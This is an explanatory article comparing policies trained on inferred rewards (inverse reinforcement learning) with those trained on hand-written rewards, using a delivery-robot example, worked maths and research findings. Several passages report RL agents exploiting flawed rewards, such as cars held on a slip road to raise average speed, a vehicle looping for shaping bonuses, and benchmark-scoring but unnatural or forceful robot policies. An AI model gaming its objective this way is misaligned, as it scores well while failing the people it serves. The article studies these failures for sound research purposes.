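# Robustness of Policies Learned from Inferred Rewards Compared with Hand-Engineered Reward Functions

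## Reward functions, demonstrations and four meanings of robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function computes the reward, a number, for each step. Engineers can write this function themselves, choosing what counts and how much, or they can record people doing the task and run an algorithm that infers a reward function that would explain the recordings. This inference is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and its founders argued in 2000 that a reward function is a robust way to describe a task. Whether a policy trained on an inferred reward is more robust than one trained on a hand-engineered reward is a narrower question. The answer depends on what the policy has to be robust to and what it is compared with.

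### A delivery vehicle on the footpath

A small wheeled robot that carries groceries along a town's footpaths can serve as an example. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) shows a Starship delivery robot among the autonomous robots now in use. The usual mathematical description of such a robot's job is a Markov decision process, which has only a few parts.

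The state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, such as the vehicle's position and speed, its distance from the kerb, and the positions of pedestrians. An action is something the vehicle can do next, here a steering angle and a speed. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. For example, braking on dry paving almost always ends in a prompt stop, while braking on wet leaves sometimes ends in a slide. A policy is the rule by which the vehicle chooses an action in each state.

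A reward function for the vehicle might give +1 for each metre of progress towards the customer, −5 for each second spent within half a metre of a pedestrian, and −100 for dropping off the kerb. The return is the total reward over the trip, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every starting state.

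People judge the trips by the true reward, which may differ from the reward that the vehicle trained on. Regret measures how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. If the best policy earns 200 per trip under the true reward and the trained one earns 170, the regret is 30, regardless of how the trained policy scores under the training reward.

In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) explain why this kind of measure is better than comparing reward functions or policies directly. Two reward functions can contain different numbers but have the same optimal policy, because doubling every reward, or adding 7 to each, doesn't change which policy is optimal. Two policies can choose the same action in every state except the one at the edge of the kerb, where a mistake could be serious. Arora and Doshi therefore compare the values that the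 demonstrator's policy and the learned policy achieve, both under the true reward. The evaluator must know the true reward to do this, which is easy in a simulation but much harder when that reward is whatever the residents of a town want from a delivery vehicle.

### Three routes to a policy

Engineers can write a reward by hand and then optimise it. Writing one is trivial for some tasks, such as chess, where Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A reward for driving is harder to write. Arora and Doshi sketch one for a car letting another merge onto a motorway, with +1 for an action that reduces the difference in speed between the two cars and −1 for one that increases it. This covers matching speeds but not the gaps to the cars in front and behind, which need more terms and tuning. Abbeel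 and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), attribute the difficulty to trade-offs between the things a driver wants, and The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* illustrates it by asking exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Still, Arora and Doshi grant that a rough reward is enough in many domains.

The IRL route starts with demonstrations. A human operator steers the vehicle by remote control for a few weeks while it logs states and actions. An algorithm then looks for a reward function that explains the operator's choices, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy on the result. The two kinds of reward often have the same form, a weighted sum of features:

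R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each feature φ is a measured quantity, such as distance to the kerb, and each w is the weight on that feature. People choose the weights in a hand-engineered reward, whereas in IRL the algorithm fits them. People commonly choose the features in both cases, so an "inferred" reward of this form still involves a good deal of engineering.

The remaining route, behavioural cloning, uses the operator's log to fit a policy that predicts the operator's action from the state. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that this requires only demonstrations and standard supervised learning, with no reward function or knowledge of the dynamics. IRL, by contrast, normally needs an environment in which the agent can practise once it has the inferred reward.

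### Why copies drift

A well-known weakness of cloning is that small mistakes can compound. The log covers only the states that the operator visited. A small mistake may take the copy to a state outside the log, where its predictions are worse and it is more likely to make another. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that these compounding errors give a bound on regret that grows with the square of the task's length.

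*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out how a copied policy's errors add up. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first error. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the policy then loses that step and all later ones, or H − t + 1 steps in a task of H steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of roughly εH²/2 steps when εH is small. A vehicle that errs once in a thousand decisions loses about 5 steps on average in a trip of 100 decisions, and about 368 in a trip of 1,000.

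More demonstrations of the same sort may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. Adding laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were much alike and hardly ever showed a recovery. They then let the program drive, had the expert supply the correct steering for the states it reached, and retrained it on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off. *InfraVLA* (2026) uses the same idea with a delivery-style robot. The robot runs its cloned policy until it strays, a supervisor drives it back to the demonstrated path, and the return journey is added to the training data.

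The quadratic bound does not settle how bad the drift must be. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. They showed that the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the length of the task if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of candidate policies is simple enough and contains the expert's. Their experiments with clones of a simulated walker and an Atari player were consistent with this result. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied actions that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle. They found that a smooth deterministic copy can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps,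 even when the system damps out disturbances by itself. Their result also covers IRL if the learner gets no further interaction with the environment, so inferring a reward is not enough to prevent the problem. In their experiments, it helped to commit to several actions at a time or to use a richer kind of randomised policy. They also proved that plain cloning works when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out.

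### Ng and Russell's argument

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that introduced IRL, makes the classic argument for inferring a reward function instead of learning a policy directly. Ng and Russell considered the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient).

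The delivery vehicle illustrates the point about succinctness, since its reward function fits on three lines but its policy needs an action for every combination of position, speed and surrounding pedestrians. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a more formal version of the advantage. It describes settings in which a learner who knows that the demonstrator's reward belongs to a small set of candidates can earn as much as the demonstrator, even though cloning the demonstrator is impossible.

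Transfer matters when the company sends the vehicle to a second town. A cloned policy has learned the turns of the first town, but the reward (make progress, keep clear of people, stay off the road) still applies, and the company can train a new policy on it. Arora and Doshi add that even a change in how noisy the dynamics are can make an old policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, whereas a reward may only need to be extended to cover any new states.

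Ng and Russell's argument compares a reward with a policy, regardless of where the reward came from. A hand-engineered reward is as short as an inferred one, often shorter, and it transfers to the second town just as easily. If Ng and Russell are entirely right, their argument favours both kinds of reward equally over a cloned policy, so it is not evidence that inferred rewards are more robust than hand-engineered ones.

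It is also unclear whether they are entirely right. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list the claim as a presupposition of IRL, which seems fair. Rawat and Rust give an example of how transfer can fail. In their behavioural model, the demonstrator picks better actions with higher probability. Suppose the reward is defined as the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator picks action a in state s. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, but it only restates the policy, and solving the same model with it under different dynamics returns the old policy unchanged. A reward function can therefore transfer no better than a copy of the policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that transfer to new dynamics is not guaranteed for a wide class of behavioural models. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026),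 a review of research on how people choose routes, treats transfer as conditional on the learned reward capturing a stable preference rather than the quirks of one city or its sensors.

### Robust to what?

Wet leaves double the vehicle's braking distance, which changes the dynamics but not the goal or the streets. The company can test robustness to this change in two ways. It can leave the old policy in the vehicle and see whether it still stops in time, or it can keep the reward, train a new policy on slippery paths, and see how well that one drives. The second is a test of transfer, which is what Ng and Russell's argument concerns. Once training ends, a policy that came from a reward is a fixed rule like any other, and its origin does not help it stop sooner. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a severe form of the case without retraining on the new dynamics. The learner has demonstrations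 from the old environment but only unlabelled recordings from the new one, and the dynamics may shift in any way. The safeguard is a policy that may decline to act.

Robustness to new situations is a separate matter. Suppose a street market fills the square. The vehicle's brakes work as before, but it is now among stalls and trailing cables that appeared in no demonstration and that no engineer anticipated. The reward function still assigns a number to every state there, but if its features do not distinguish a cable from bare paving, those numbers cannot guide the vehicle away from the cables.

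A policy can also fail under harder optimisation, even when the town and the vehicle stay the same. Suppose the penalty for closeness to pedestrians relies on a sensor at the front. A lightly trained policy drives forwards, and the reward seems fine. After ten times as much training, the agent learns that reversing through a crowd incurs no penalty. The flaw was in the reward from the start, but the weaker optimiser never reached it. Researchers use the term reward exploitation for cases where a policy scores highly on the reward function but fails at what the function was meant to represent.

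Lastly, the inputs may be wrong. A miscalibrated sensor that places the kerb 20 centimetres too far away endangers the vehicle however its policy was produced. Flawed demonstrations harm only the methods that learn from them. An operator who habitually cut across a flower bed corrupts the cloned policy and may corrupt the inferred reward. A hand-engineered reward is unaffected by that operator, though the engineer may guess a weight badly. If the sensor was already faulty during the demonstrations, the reward-inference algorithm can build the fault into the reward.

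A method may do well on one of these kinds of robustness and badly on another. For example, giving the reward a thousand learned features might help it handle the market square, but would plausibly also give a strong optimiser more errors to exploit.

### Better than what?

Experimenters can compare a policy trained on an inferred reward with one cloned from demonstrations, one produced by another inference method, or one trained on a hand-engineered reward. Only the last comparison bears directly on whether inferring a reward works better than writing one by hand.

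A policy trained on an inferred reward may beat a cloned policy only because it practised in the environment. The clone learned from a fixed log, while the other policy usually experienced the consequences of its own mistakes. A policy trained on a crude hand-engineered reward would have had the same practice. Clones also vary a great deal in strength. One that learned from recoveries, as the kart did, is a much stronger baseline than one that learned only from clean expert laps, and the choice of loss or action format can matter as much.

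Beating another inference method shows that a new method infers rewards from demonstrations better, but not that it outperforms a hand-engineered reward. Suppose a new algorithm reduces the delivery vehicle's kerb strikes from 25 per thousand trips to 15. The three-line reward from earlier might produce 8 strikes or 80, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

The relevant result is that a policy trained on an inferred reward beats one trained on a hand-engineered reward, provided that both had the same training algorithm, amount of practice and sensors. This comparison still omits cloning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs, but it also reports that human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not. The significance of a win also depends on how good the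 hand-engineered reward was. The +1 and −1 reward for merging cars is a first sketch, which Arora and Doshi present as needing more tuning. Beating it would show very little about whether an algorithm could beat a reward that a team of engineers had spent a year correcting.

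## How reward functions are engineered, and how they go wrong

Engineers refine a reward function mostly by repeating one cycle. They choose features, assign each a weight, and may add shaping terms, which are extra rewards that guide learning but aren't part of the goal. Then they train a policy, watch what it does, and adjust the reward.

### The design cycle

The list of features can get long. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A reward function doesn't reward or penalize anything the engineers leave out. The delivery vehicle's three-line reward has no term for hard braking, so a policy trained on it may well brake hard enough to break the eggs on board.

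The weights in a reward function set trade-offs between features, sometimes ones that nobody would have chosen deliberately. If a vehicle loses 5 points per second near a pedestrian and 100 points for dropping off the kerb, it scores higher by driving off the kerb when this avoids 21 seconds near a pedestrian.

Engineers add shaping, which rewards behaviour that usually leads to a good outcome, because the outcomes they care about often arrive late. If the vehicle received reward only on reaching the customer, an untrained agent might wander for a long time before it received any. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 clearly used shaping, for instance by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian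 more room. One of the 13 papers, on a racing game, acknowledged that its cars missed the best line round the track partly because the reward held them to the centre.

Designers usually adjust a reward by trial and error. All eight author teams who described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum and changed the weights or features until the policy looked satisfactory. This can only correct faults that turn up in testing, and it isn't obvious which tests will expose a fault. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes an algorithm that picks test environments for the designer. In experiments with a simulated designer, it led to better rewards than picking environments at random or by how difficult they looked. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed.

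### Safe shaping and a profitable loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping terms are safe. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this to its reward, where γ is the discount factor:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever Φ is. The reason becomes clear on adding up the extra terms over a trip:

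[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided the potential is 0 where the trip ends or, if the trip never ends, potentials stay within a fixed range. Every policy starts from the same state, so each policy's total reward changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

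A different kind of bonus can change the ranking. Suppose the delivery vehicle starts ten steps from the customer, earns 20 for the delivery and nothing else, and γ is 0.99. Driving straight there is worth 20 × 0.99⁹, or about 18.3. To speed up learning, an engineer adds +1 for every step that brings the vehicle nearer to the customer, but forgets to penalize steps away. The vehicle can now roll forward and back forever, collecting the bonus on every other step, which is worth 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, or about 50.3. Driving straight to the customer is worth only 27.8, because the bonuses stop when the trip ends, so the optimal policy never delivers the groceries.

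The safe version uses a potential. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, suggest using the negative distance to the target as the potential for a robotic arm, which also works here. If the potential Φ is minus the number of steps left, the first step forward adds 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and a step back adds 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.9. Over the whole trip, either policy gains exactly 10.

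| Reward | Deliver directly | Roll back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | 18.3 | 0 |
| Delivery, plus 1 per step nearer | 27.8 | 50.3 |
| Delivery, plus the potential-based term | 28.3 | 10 |

The vehicle's original reward of +1 per metre of progress has the same loophole unless driving away from the customer costs about as much.

According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, potential-based terms are also the only additions that are certain not to make a worse policy optimal, unless the engineer knows something more about the environment. But this guarantee doesn't cover what an agent learns in a limited time, and it can't repair a goal that the engineers stated wrongly. It also requires them to write down the goal separately from the shaping. Knox and colleagues studied in detail eight of the driving papers that used shaping, and none described such a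 separation.

### Thirty designers and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design reward functions for their study *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. The participants came from four US research universities and had all studied or used reinforcement learning. Seventeen were PhD students, and most of the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour, and the designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

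The Hungry Thirsty task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Its true reward is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise was sufficient, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

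Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that encoded the wrong task, meaning that its optimal policy did worse than the best possible one in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these errors didn't show up in the easier layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave +1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, +0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The optimal policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the states looks sensible. The agent collects 0.3 at nearly every step and never risks a long walk back from the food at −1 a step. Most participants (83%) scored the states this way, by how good each one seemed in itself, and only about 30% mentioned how reward accumulates over time.

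Booth and colleagues also asked whether designers fit a reward to one learning algorithm. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm, on 5,196 versions of the four numbers and ranked the versions by true reward. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate produced an almost unrelated ranking, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, an agent trained on a discarded reward was fed on about 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for an agent trained on the reward that the same designer submitted.

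The 68% figure needs some care because "clearly beat" meant an average of only four more fed steps per 200-step episode. The study also covers only one toy task and an hour's work. A professional team with more time would presumably catch more errors, but most real tasks need reward functions with many more than four numbers.

Overfitting can bias comparisons between hand-engineered and inferred rewards. If engineers tuned their reward with one algorithm and the experimenter trains both policies with another, the hand-engineered reward may do worse for that reason alone. Booth and colleagues say the errors support the proposal in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) to treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants.

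### Better agents, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how reward exploitation depends on an agent's capability, using four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote true rewards for these environments and nine flawed rewards to train agents on. Some of the flawed rewards had the right features with the wrong weights. Others replaced a feature with a plausible substitute, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or measured a feature over only part of the road. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

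For five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents earned lower true reward, and in four of those five the behaviour changed suddenly at some network size. In the clearest case, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all traffic. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size kept their cars stopped on the slip road. The cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered the waiting ones, so average speed rose even though the average commute took longer.

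Factors other than network size also mattered. True reward fell with longer training in Riverraid, with finer control of acceleration in traffic and, slightly, with more infection testing in the pandemic simulation. The flawed rewards were not absurd, since in most cases they correlated positively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

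More capable agents do not always do worse on a flawed reward. Four of the nine that Pan and colleagues tested caused no such drop, and in one version of Riverraid the larger networks flew better and scored more. The insulin case is debatable. The larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money. They also introduced the flaws deliberately, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The experiment shows that a hand-engineered reward can fail under strong optimisation, but it included no inferred rewards, so it does not show whether one would have failed too.

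### Reward code written by language models

Large language models can now do much of the design work. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an early system, automated the whole cycle. It gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code with the reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, a standard algorithm trained a policy on each, and the system kept the candidate whose policy scored best. GPT-4 then received a summary of how each part of that reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. Five rounds in each of five separate runs produced 400 candidates per task. The resulting rewards fall on the border between hand-engineered and inferred, because no person chooses the weights and no algorithm fits them to demonstrations.

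The human rewards came with the benchmarks and were written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed them on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. This figure probably includes ties, because Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all 9 tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which adds up to 24 of 29, or 83%. The training settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmarks' makers had tuned the settings for those rewards. However, Eureka could choose among hundreds of candidates using the same score that decided the comparison, while the human rewards were used unchanged. The result is therefore better evidence that a large search is effective than that GPT-4 has good judgement about rewards.

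On a selection of the tasks, Eureka did even better when it started from the human reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at combining them, which fits what happened in Hungry Thirsty.

Later systems changed how candidate reward functions are searched and judged. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidates in a tree so that the search can return to earlier ones. *RDA* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to split an instruction into subtasks, write a reward component for each and inspect the trained policy visually. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) combined a vision-language model's preferences with human feedback to design rewards for a racing game. It started from text instructions alone and produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, an existing champion-level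 agent.

The broadest comparison so far, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), tested six published methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. REvolve performed best on most groups of tasks, and the other methods were hard to tell apart. Of 30 refinements to the procedure, only four clearly helped. Extra rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights, much as human engineers do.

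Four of the six methods ranked their candidates by the benchmark's hand-written reward or success test. Automation has therefore moved some of the hand-engineering from the training reward to the measure of success, where it can still go wrong. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, 9 of 67 policies for a humanoid robot earned at least 75% of the target on the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped backwards earned a comparable score. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. These flaws were accidental, unlike the deliberately introduced ones that Pan and colleagues studied.

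Replacing the score with a judge that watches the robot doesn't solve the problem yet. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* is a small study whose raters were two of its authors. Their ratings of whether the robot had done the task matched the benchmark well only for simple arm movements (a rank correlation of 0.78, against 0.36 for care tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid). Contact force and speed are hard to see on video. The vision-language model's ratings were furthest from the benchmark for the highest-scoring policies, which are the most important ones to distinguish in a search.

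*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar gap between the reward and the intended behaviour. A four-legged robot told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs, drag its hind legs and still earn a high reward for moving forward. In ROOT, a video-language model reviews each trained policy, and the system uses the reviews to choose which reward to revise and how. A video-language model rated ROOT's policies 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. Human raters preferred ROOT's policies in 51–63% of pairs, barely above chance at the low end.

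The model's ratings are also hard to interpret. For trotting, an older method was rated 4.61 and scored 9.8% on a simulator-based measure of survival, speed, footfall and smoothness, while ROOT was rated 4.67 and scored 86.8%. The ratings could be this close partly because the older method's robot trotted well but at the wrong speed, in which case the ratings miss part of the task. Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT only with other automated methods, so their results can't show whether it beats a hand-written reward.

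### What a written reward does well

An engineer can read a hand-engineered reward function and notice that it gives points for steps towards the customer but deducts none for steps away. *RF-Agent* acknowledges this advantage of hand-written rewards but notes that they take a lot of expertise. Ma and colleagues claim the same advantage for Eureka's code, and contrast it with the "black-box" rewards that IRL produces. The contrast is fair for a reward stored in a neural network, but less so for a weighted sum of named features, which is readable whether a person or an algorithm set the weights. People can also misjudge a reward they can read. The participants in Hungry Thirsty had only four numbers to read, and more than half still missed what the numbers implied.

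A written reward can also penalise events that nobody has demonstrated. The delivery company can assign a reward of −100 to a vehicle falling off the kerb without having a recording of one doing so, and can change the value to −1,000 the same day. But the engineers must think of the event first, and the vehicle must be able to detect it.

Perhaps the biggest advantage of a reward function is that it can specify the goal without specifying how to reach it. Booth and colleagues quote Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which advises designers to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A reward for prompt, safe delivery leaves the agent free to find a better route than any human operator has taken. Rewarding lane-keeping, as some of the driving papers did, restricts this freedom.

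## How a reward function is inferred from demonstrations

IRL algorithms automate much the same cycle that engineers follow by hand, but they compare the policy with recorded demonstrations rather than rely on an engineer's judgement. According to Gammelli and colleagues, most of them alternate between updating the reward function and updating the policy to maximise it, until the results settle. For the delivery vehicle, an algorithm might start with a guess at the penalty for driving on grass and work out how a vehicle maximising that reward would drive. If this vehicle crosses more grass than the human drivers did, the algorithm raises the penalty and tries again.

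More than one reward function can fit the same demonstrations. For example, if every weight is zero, all policies earn the same reward, so whatever the drivers did was optimal. IRL methods differ mainly in how they choose among the reward functions that fit and how they work out the behaviour that a reward produces.

### Two patches of grass

Suppose the vehicle's route passes two patches of grass, each 5 m across. At site 1 the remote drivers can cross the grass or take a 10 m detour along the path, and 90% of them take the detour. At site 2 the detour is 30 m long, and half of them take it. The features are metres driven on grass and metres driven on path. An average trip past both sites covers 3 m of grass (0.5 at site 1 and 2.5 at site 2) and 24 m of path (9 and 15).

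Let g be the cost of a metre of grass and l the cost of a metre of path, where a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Some drivers crossed at site 1 and others went round, and both choices can be optimal only if 5g = 10l. By the same reasoning, site 2 requires 5g = 30l. Both equations hold only when g = l = 0, so no other costs make all the drivers' choices optimal. An algorithm therefore has to allow for choices that aren't optimal, whether because drivers make mistakes or because they care about something the features don't include.

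### Matching features

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng proposed comparing policies by their feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of the features over a trip:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return is w · μ(π), the weights times these totals. Two policies with the same totals therefore earn the same return, whatever the weights are. This makes it possible to imitate a demonstrator whose weights are unknown:

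1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights (as a vector of length at most 1) under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is below a small threshold ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

In the example with two patches of grass, the procedure finishes quickly if we ignore discounting. Suppose the first policy always crosses, covering 10 m of grass and no path. The drivers covered less grass and more path, so the first weights penalise grass and reward path, and the best policy is then to always take the detour. The next weights penalise both, but penalise grass four times as heavily as path, and the best policy is now to go round at site 1 and cross at site 2. A mixture of these three policies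 matches the drivers exactly. On each trip the vehicle picks one of the three at random, crossing at both sites with probability 10%, at neither with probability 50%, and only at site 2 with probability 40%.

The procedure returns policies, with the weights as by-products. Abbeel and Ng note that it may never recover the demonstrator's true reward, because it guarantees only how well the resulting policy performs. They suggest that a designer could test the policies and pick one by hand, or let the computer find the best mixture. Either approach works for matching the drivers' results on the same streets, but the method is less useful to a company that wants a reward function it can use in another town.

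### Maximum entropy

Many different mixtures can match the same totals. The vehicle would also match the drivers if it crossed at both sites on 5% of trips, at neither on 45%, only at site 2 on 45% and only at site 1 on 5%. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching gives no principle for choosing between such mixtures. They chose the probability distribution over whole trips that has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads probability as evenly as it can while still matching the totals. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has the form

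p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

Here τ is a trip, f(τ) holds its feature totals, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all possible trips, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trips with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trip about 2.7 times as likely. This is an assumption about how people behave, and if it is wrong, the inferred weights can be wrong too.

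Z cancels when one probability is divided by another, so the logarithm of the odds between two routes is just the difference in their rewards. At site 1 the odds are 9 to 1 for the detour, and at site 2 they are even:

5g − 10l = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

5g − 30l = ln 1 = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 20l ≈ 2.20, so l ≈ 0.11 and g ≈ 0.66. The penalty for a metre of grass is therefore about six times the penalty for a metre of path. This ratio comes entirely from site 2, where the drivers were indifferent. Site 1 sets the scale of the penalties, which reflects how consistent the drivers were. Doubling both penalties would leave the ratio unchanged, but the model would then predict that 99% of drivers take the detour at site 1.

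A real street network has far too many routes to solve this way. The algorithm instead improves the weights step by step, following the gradient of the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrations):

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ p(τ) f(τ)

The first term is the average feature totals in the demonstrations, and the second is the totals that the model predicts. With both weights at zero, the model predicts an even split at both sites, which averages 5 m of grass and 20 m of path per trip. The drivers averaged 3 m of grass and 24 m of path, so the gradient is −2 for grass and +4 for path. A step of 0.005 times the gradient changes the weights to −0.01 for grass and +0.02 for path. With these weights, the model predicts that 66% of drivers will take the long detour at site 2, which is too many, so the next step lowers the weight on path. The weights eventually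 settle at −0.66 for grass and −0.11 for path, where the predicted totals equal the demonstrated ones.

Ziebart and colleagues compute the predicted totals in two passes, without listing every route. The backward pass starts at the destination and adds up the exponentiated rewards of all routes to it from each place. These sums give the probability of each turn. The forward pass begins at the starting point and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each road.

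The 2008 formula is only an approximation when actions have random outcomes. Rawat and Rust explain that it makes the modelled demonstrator too risk-seeking, because it counts the randomness in the environment as well as in the demonstrator's choices. A later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Rawat and Rust show that maximum causal entropy is nearly identical to a family of models that economists developed separately to study people's decisions over time.

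### What one site leaves open

If the company had recorded only site 1, it would have one equation for two unknowns. Every row of this table fits the recordings perfectly:

| Cost of path per metre (l) | Cost of grass per metre (g) | Predicted detours at site 1 | Predicted detours at site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.18 | 0.09 | 90% | 99.7% |
| 0 | 0.44 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.11 | 0.66 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 1.44 | 90% | 0.04% |

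Starting from zero, the gradient method would end at the first row, where driving along the path is a small reward in itself. A million more recorded trips past site 1 wouldn't change this. The drivers' choices at site 2 show which row is right, because the trade-off there is different.

If the model has a third feature, metres of ice, but no driver ever encountered ice, the demonstrated and predicted totals for ice are both zero. The gradient for its weight is then also zero, so the weight keeps its starting value, though any other value would fit the recordings equally well. If that value is zero, a metre of ice carries no penalty while a metre of path carries a penalty of 0.11, and the trained vehicle will go out of its way to drive on ice. If the drivers could have crossed ice but had avoided it, the model would have predicted more metres of ice than they drove, and the penalty would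 have risen.

### Adversarial inference

The original maximum entropy algorithm works only when the dynamics are known and there are few enough states to go through one by one, which rules out, for instance, a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. Rawat and Rust describe an intermediate method, guided cost learning, that replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and estimated the predicted totals from sampled trips. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) turned the comparison with demonstrations into a classification problem.

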